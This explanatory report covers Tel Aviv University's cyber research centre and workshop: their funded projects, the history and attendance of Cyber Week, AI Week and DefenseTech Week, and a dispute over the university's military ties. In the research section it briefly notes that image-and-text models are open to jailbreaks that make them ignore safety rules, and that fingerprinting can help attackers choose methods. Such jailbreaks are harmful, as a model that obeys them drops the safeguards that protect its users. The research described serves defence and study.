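Ben-Gal's new project combines people with AI to answer misinformation with "counter narratives", messages that offer a different account of the same events. A model could, for example, draft replies quickly while people check that they are true and likely to persuade. The centre also supported an earlier project on misinformation, in which Meyrav Shoham and Shira Dvir Gvirsman proposed to test whether making false stories harder to read makes them less appealing.

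Tomer Geva, of the management school, and Ariel Goldstein, of the Hebrew University, plan to detect AI-generated content through cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. If people and models make different errors, the differences could help tell them apart. The word "adversarial" in the title suggests that they are also interested in content made to escape detection. Such content would be a hard test, since a model that learned to imitate human errors could defeat the method.

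Raja Giryes, an electrical engineer, is studying models that process both images and text. These models sometimes hallucinate, for instance by describing an object that is not in the picture. They are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a model to ignore its safety rules. A model can have one of these problems without the other, so fixing hallucinations will not necessarily stop jailbreaks.

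Mahmood Sharif and Bremler-Barr are working on FiLLM, a method of fingerprinting systems built on large language models. Fingerprinting generally means identifying a system from its behaviour, such as using a chatbot's answers to work out which model it runs on. A customer could use this to check that a supplier is running the model it promised, and an attacker could use it to choose a method that works on that model. An earlier version of the Blavatnik ICRC results titled this project "Securing the Future of AI in Healthcare". The centre may have corrected an error, or the researchers may have changed their plans considerably.

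Yaniv Harel and Liron David's project applies cryptography to the security of AI models. Cryptography can keep a stolen copy of a model unreadable, or prove that nobody has altered a model since its release. It cannot make a model's answers correct, so the project addresses a different problem from Giryes's.

Nachum Dershowitz, a computer scientist, is designing a theoretical game with several players to compare ethical frameworks. In a simple version, one player might always choose the action with the best total outcome while another never breaks a promise. Running the same situations with different mixes of players would show which rules lead to cooperation and which leave a player open to exploitation. The results would depend heavily on how the game awards points, which is partly an ethical choice.

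Of the six lead researchers, only Geva is from a social science or management faculty, and none is from law. That is a smaller share than the one-third the centre reports for its earlier grants, even though an interdisciplinary approach counted towards the score. The grants last up to 24 months, so some projects may not finish until 2027.

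## Who runs Cyber Week, and how close are the organisers to the state?

The centre and the workshop run Cyber Week with the National Cyber Directorate. The Foreign Ministry is also a partner and helps bring guests from abroad. The two university bodies also hold an annual DefenseTech Week with the Ministry of Defense, and that event has drawn them into a dispute about the university's military ties.

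### From one day to a week

The event began in 2011. Ben-Israel, its co-founder, told The Jerusalem Post in 2022 that it started as a one-day conference and kept growing because the organisers also had to cover law, ransomware, psychology and business. The third conference, on 12 June 2013, still lasted one day. Its invitation, the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *3rd Annual International Cyber Security Conference* (2013), lists the workshop and the National Cyber Bureau as hosts.

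By September 2014 the conference lasted two days and was the main event of a larger "Cyber Week 2014". The new centre had joined the workshop, the Bureau and the Prime Minister's Office as a host, according to a press release in *Israeli leaders, experts, focus on cyber-security*, published by San Diego Jewish World. In 2017 Cyber Week ran for five days, from 25 to 29 June.

Both bodies can therefore claim Cyber Week. The workshop launched the series and still co-hosts it, so it can fairly call the event its "crown jewel". The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center writes that it "organizes and hosts" Cyber Week, but this can be true only from 2014, when the centre opened.

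In practice the same people did the work of both the centre and the workshop. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's archive lists Gili Drob-Heistein, the manager of both bodies, under a different affiliation at each annual conference from 2014 to 2016. Tel Aviv University's *Two weeks of Life-Changing, Life-Saving Tech* (2025) credits the centre with running Cyber Week, AI Week and DefenseTech Week, but also lists the workshop as a host of all three.

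### What each organiser contributes

The university bodies provide the campus, the staff and the conference chairman, Ben-Israel, and handle much of the business side. Admission was free in 2022, but the centre charged partners to co-host a bilateral roundtable, according to Blavatnik ICRC's *CyberWeek 2022 save the date*. Cyber Week also has corporate sponsors, which in 2025 included Google, Microsoft and the law firm Shibolet, according to JNS's *CyberWeek 2025 highlights Israel’s role in global cybersecurity* (2025).

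The Directorate gives the event official standing, and its heads spoke there in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They have used the conference to tell an international audience how the government sees current threats. The head of its predecessor, the Bureau, spoke every year from 2014 to 2016, as did Prime Minister Netanyahu.

The Foreign Ministry contributes mainly through its contacts. It brings delegations, works with the organisers on meetings for ambassadors, and has supplied session chairs, including its cyber coordinator, Iddo Moed, who chaired a session on international stability in cyberspace in 2016. That year's opening speakers included the US deputy secretary of homeland security and the head of a Chinese government cybersecurity bureau.

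Descriptions of the partnership vary from year to year. Blavatnik ICRC's *Cyber Week* page lists the Foreign Ministry as a joint organiser, while the university's 2025 account lists it as a collaborator, along with the city of Tel Aviv and two export bodies. A press release on PR Newswire (2023) also names the Ministry of Economy as a joint organiser. None of these sources gives a budget, so it is unclear how much of the cost the state covers.

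### How many people attend?

Most attendance figures come from publicity, some of it written before the event. The table includes figures from *Cyber Week at Tel Aviv University 2018*, published by Ramot, the university's technology transfer company, and *Cyber Week 2024*, published by AFTAU, the university's Australian friends' association.

| Edition | People | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
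| 2014 | Over 400 guests | 40 | San Diego Jewish World |
| 2018 | Over 8,000 | Over 80 | Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center |
| 2018 | Over 8,000 | Over 60 | Ramot |
| 2022 | Over 9,000 | Over 80 | Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center |
| 2023 | 11,000 | Over 99 | Cyber Week |
| 2024, with AI Week | 7,000 | Not given | AFTAU |
| 2025, all three weeks | 8,500 | Not given | Tel Aviv University |
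| 2025 | Over 11,000 | 99 | JNS |

A figure of over 5,000 attendees from more than 50 countries at Cyber Week 2016 is unconfirmed. The workshop's archive lists 43 speakers for that year's main conference but gives no attendance figure.

For 2018, the centre's count of countries is better than Ramot's, because the centre gave it after the event and Ramot's came from an invitation. The 9,000 figure for 2022 also comes from an invitation. Blavatnik ICRC printed the same figure in the 2023 programme, so it may describe the 2022 edition or an earlier one.

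The two attendance figures for 2025 cannot both be right. The university counted 8,500 people at three conferences combined, including 2,000 at DefenseTech Week. That leaves 6,500 for Cyber Week and AI Week together, far below the 11,000 that JNS reported for Cyber Week alone. The university's figure is safer to use, because JNS published its article during the conference and probably repeated old publicity, as its numbers almost exactly match those for 2023.

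The number of countries is also a poor measure of how international the audience is. In 2024, during the war in Gaza, 12% of participants, or about 840 people, came from abroad.

### AI Week

The organisers added AI Week in 2019. The centre, the workshop and TAD now host it in collaboration with the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology companies. It covers AI research and its uses. The 2025 programme included a panel on creativity and a full day on health, which covered work on predicting how a cancer will grow and respond to treatment.

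AI Week has become hard to separate from Cyber Week. The two formed a single four-day event in 2024 and ran alongside each other in 2025. AI is also now one of Cyber Week's main subjects.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Blavatnik ICRC reported that the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 forced it to postpone all three conferences to December. Cyber Week still had about 35 events, including full-day tracks on disinformation and quantum research and closed sessions for policymakers. A Chinese official had helped to open the conference in 2016, but in 2025 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called China the most significant cyber threat to the United States.

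The centre first announced the 2026 edition for 22–25 June, but it also moved and took place on 9–12 November. Israel Trade's *Israel Cyber Week and AI Week 2026* (2025) had invited people to join an official delegation on the June dates. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop still describes Cyber Week as a summer conference, although neither of the last two editions was held in summer.

According to the Hebrew news report *לא רק נשק גרעיני* (קמפינסקי, 2026), Yossi Karadi, the Directorate's head, warned on 10 November that Iran is developing AI for cyberattacks that could harm countries around the world. He argued that an attacker needs only one model and one target and can choose when to strike, while defenders must protect many organisations around the clock from attacks made with many different models.

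Karadi was most worried about attrition, in which a country loses without a single decisive attack because it recovers more slowly than its enemies strike. For example, if attackers disable ten organisations a month and the country can restore only eight, 24 will be out of action after a year. This was a change of emphasis from 2025, when Karadi told the conference to prepare for "no-bullet wars" that begin and end in cyberspace.

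The quoted parts of the speech give no examples of Iranian attacks that used AI, so they show what the Directorate believes but not how far Iran has progressed in using AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI*, an interview published twelve days later, Karadi said that no cyberattack had seriously disrupted daily life in Israel in three years of war, and that the attacks that succeeded had hit smaller organisations and individuals.

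Cyber Week is also a trade event. The Foreign Ministry and the foreign trade arm of the Ministry of Economy brought 15 delegations, about 150 people, in 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *На Неделю кибербезопасности и искусственного интеллекта в Израиль прибыли делегации* (2026). The delegates came from countries including the United States, Germany, Kenya, India and Vietnam, and included investors from Texas and 14 heads of information security at American companies. They met Israeli technology companies and visited a quantum computing centre. One stated aim was to increase Israeli exports.

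### Smaller meetings and exercises

The organisers also hold smaller events, many of them for invited guests. The Senior Cyber Forum is a closed series for executives. The workshop's archive includes an "Executive Cyber Forum" from March 2022, probably part of the same series, where academics and officials discussed ransomware. In December 2024 the organisers started a club for companies' security chiefs, with a former national police commissioner as its first keynote speaker.

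Ambassadors' summits bring foreign diplomats to the university. The first, in April 2015, had speakers from the Bureau, the Foreign Ministry and both university bodies. Later summits covered AI and digital health. Academics also speak at the summits. Joachim Meyer, whose work on security warnings the centre funded, spoke in 2016.

At Cyber Week in June 2024, participants practised handling an attack in a live simulation run with the company Cytactic, according to Cyber Week's *Crisis Management* programme. That year's conference for teenagers, which was meant to prepare them for careers in technology and for technical military service, drew 600 people.

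The workshop's exercise on election integrity, on 25 May 2026, had three scenarios:

- tens of thousands of fake accounts spreading a message artificially
- deepfakes meant to lower turnout and damage trust in institutions
- leaked personal data used to send each voter a tailored message

The exercise led to recommendations for Israel's Central Elections Committee, including expert briefings on AI and a rapid-response plan. After Israel's election later that year, Karadi said that no attacker had got far enough into a system to cause serious concern about the integrity of the process. That is reassuring about hacking, but the exercise was mostly about persuasion, which can succeed without anyone breaking into a computer.

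### DefenseTech Week

DefenseTech Week began as a two-day DefenseTech Summit in December 2024. The centre and the workshop organised the summit, which the university hosted with the Ministry of Defense's research and development directorate, according to Tel Aviv University (2024). Ben-Israel once headed that directorate. In 2025 Israel National News listed him as conference chairman, alongside the ministry's director general and the directorate's current head, Daniel Gold.

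The event is partly a marketplace. Blavatnik ICRC's *DefenseTech Week* page describes it as a place to show "battle-tested innovations" and to connect armed forces, start-ups and investors. The 2025 edition had more than 80 speakers and two investor events. In a linked competition, 24 teams worked on problems soldiers face in the field.

Accounts differ on who leads Cyber Week. The university says that its two bodies host the event and the ministry collaborates, while JNS (2025) reported that the ministry's directorate organised it in collaboration with the two bodies.

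### The dispute over military ties

Peli (2026) criticised DefenseTech Week in *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts*, published in +972 Magazine on 4 December 2026, the day after that year's conference ended. The speakers included Gold and the heads of the arms makers Israel Aerospace Industries and Tomer, and the agenda covered drones, robotic combat vehicles and AI-directed warfare. Peli argued that Israel's defence industry has long supplied the means to surveil, expel and kill Palestinians. In Peli's view, the university shows which uses of science it considers desirable by cultivating ties with this industry, and so becomes complicit in the harm.

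The organisers publish the facts of the partnership themselves, so the disagreement is about their implications. Hosting a conference is a less direct contribution than designing a weapon, and Peli does not trace any weapon or attack to a deal made there. But the university can hardly argue that the event makes no difference, since it wrote that the 2025 event "contributed notably to the implementation of better defense systems all over the world".

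Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, made the opposite moral case at the 2026 conference, saying that Israeli innovation had saved countless lives, especially since the attack of 7 October 2023. Both claims can be true, since the industry makes systems that intercept rockets as well as weapons used in Gaza. To judge the conference more fully, we would need to know which products it helped to develop or sell.

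Much of the criticism concerns the university as a whole, so it is not evidence about the centre or the workshop. Peli also objected to the university's choice of a former senior Mossad official as vice president for industry relations. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Militarism in the Israeli Academia* (2026) discusses Erez, a programme that educates future commanders of ground forces.

The university leadership's strongest reply also concerned a separate matter, a speech by Gold. *How Tel Aviv University serves Israel's security state* (Rapoport and Porath, 2026) reported that Gold showed footage of missile launches and Israeli airstrikes in Tehran while speaking at a graduation ceremony for doctoral students on 16 July 2026. Some of the audience booed or walked out. Faculty members linked to the group Academia for Equality then wrote a letter calling the speech another step in the university's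 "growing militarization".

The president, Ariel Porat, and the rector, Noga Kronfeld-Schor, answered the faculty letter more than four months before Peli's article appeared. They apologised for inviting Gold but called the charge of militarisation "a lie and a fabrication" that helped supporters of a boycott. Their reply shows how the leadership views such criticism in general, but they were not defending DefenseTech Week.

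Tel Aviv University's undated statement *A Direct Response to Boycott Criticisms* goes further. In it, the university claims "full academic independence" from the government and the military, and points out that Stanford and MIT also work with their country's defence establishment. This shows that such ties are common, but a critic could object to them at those universities too. The university also distances itself from the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank that critics often cite, by saying it is a separate organisation. It could not say the same of the centre and the workshop, which are both part of the university.

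The centre's case for working with government dates from Ben-Israel's 2011 plan. AFTAU describes its core idea as a "magic circle" of defence and government, industry and academia that together could deal with unpredicted threats. Ben-Israel told The Jerusalem Post that countries had kept cyber knowledge secret because enemies would read anything a university published, and that Israel chose in 2011 to make it a normal civilian subject. He overstated this by claiming that no university in the world then taught cybersecurity, since computer science departments had taught cryptography and computer security for years. But the change he describes did move some of the work out of secret units and into places where outsiders could examine it.

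This argument is strongest for Cyber Week. If the attacks that succeed mostly hit small organisations and individuals, as Karadi said, a state agency needs companies and researchers to help stop them. The argument is weaker for DefenseTech Week, where the main partner is a defence ministry and many of the products are weapons.

The organisers have hosted criticism of the state despite being close to it. In April 2024, six months after Hamas's attack, the workshop held a conference on how intelligence agencies reach their assessments, including talks on why Israel had failed to foresee the attack. At least five of the speakers had headed military intelligence, so they were well placed to explain the failure but were also judging their own former service.
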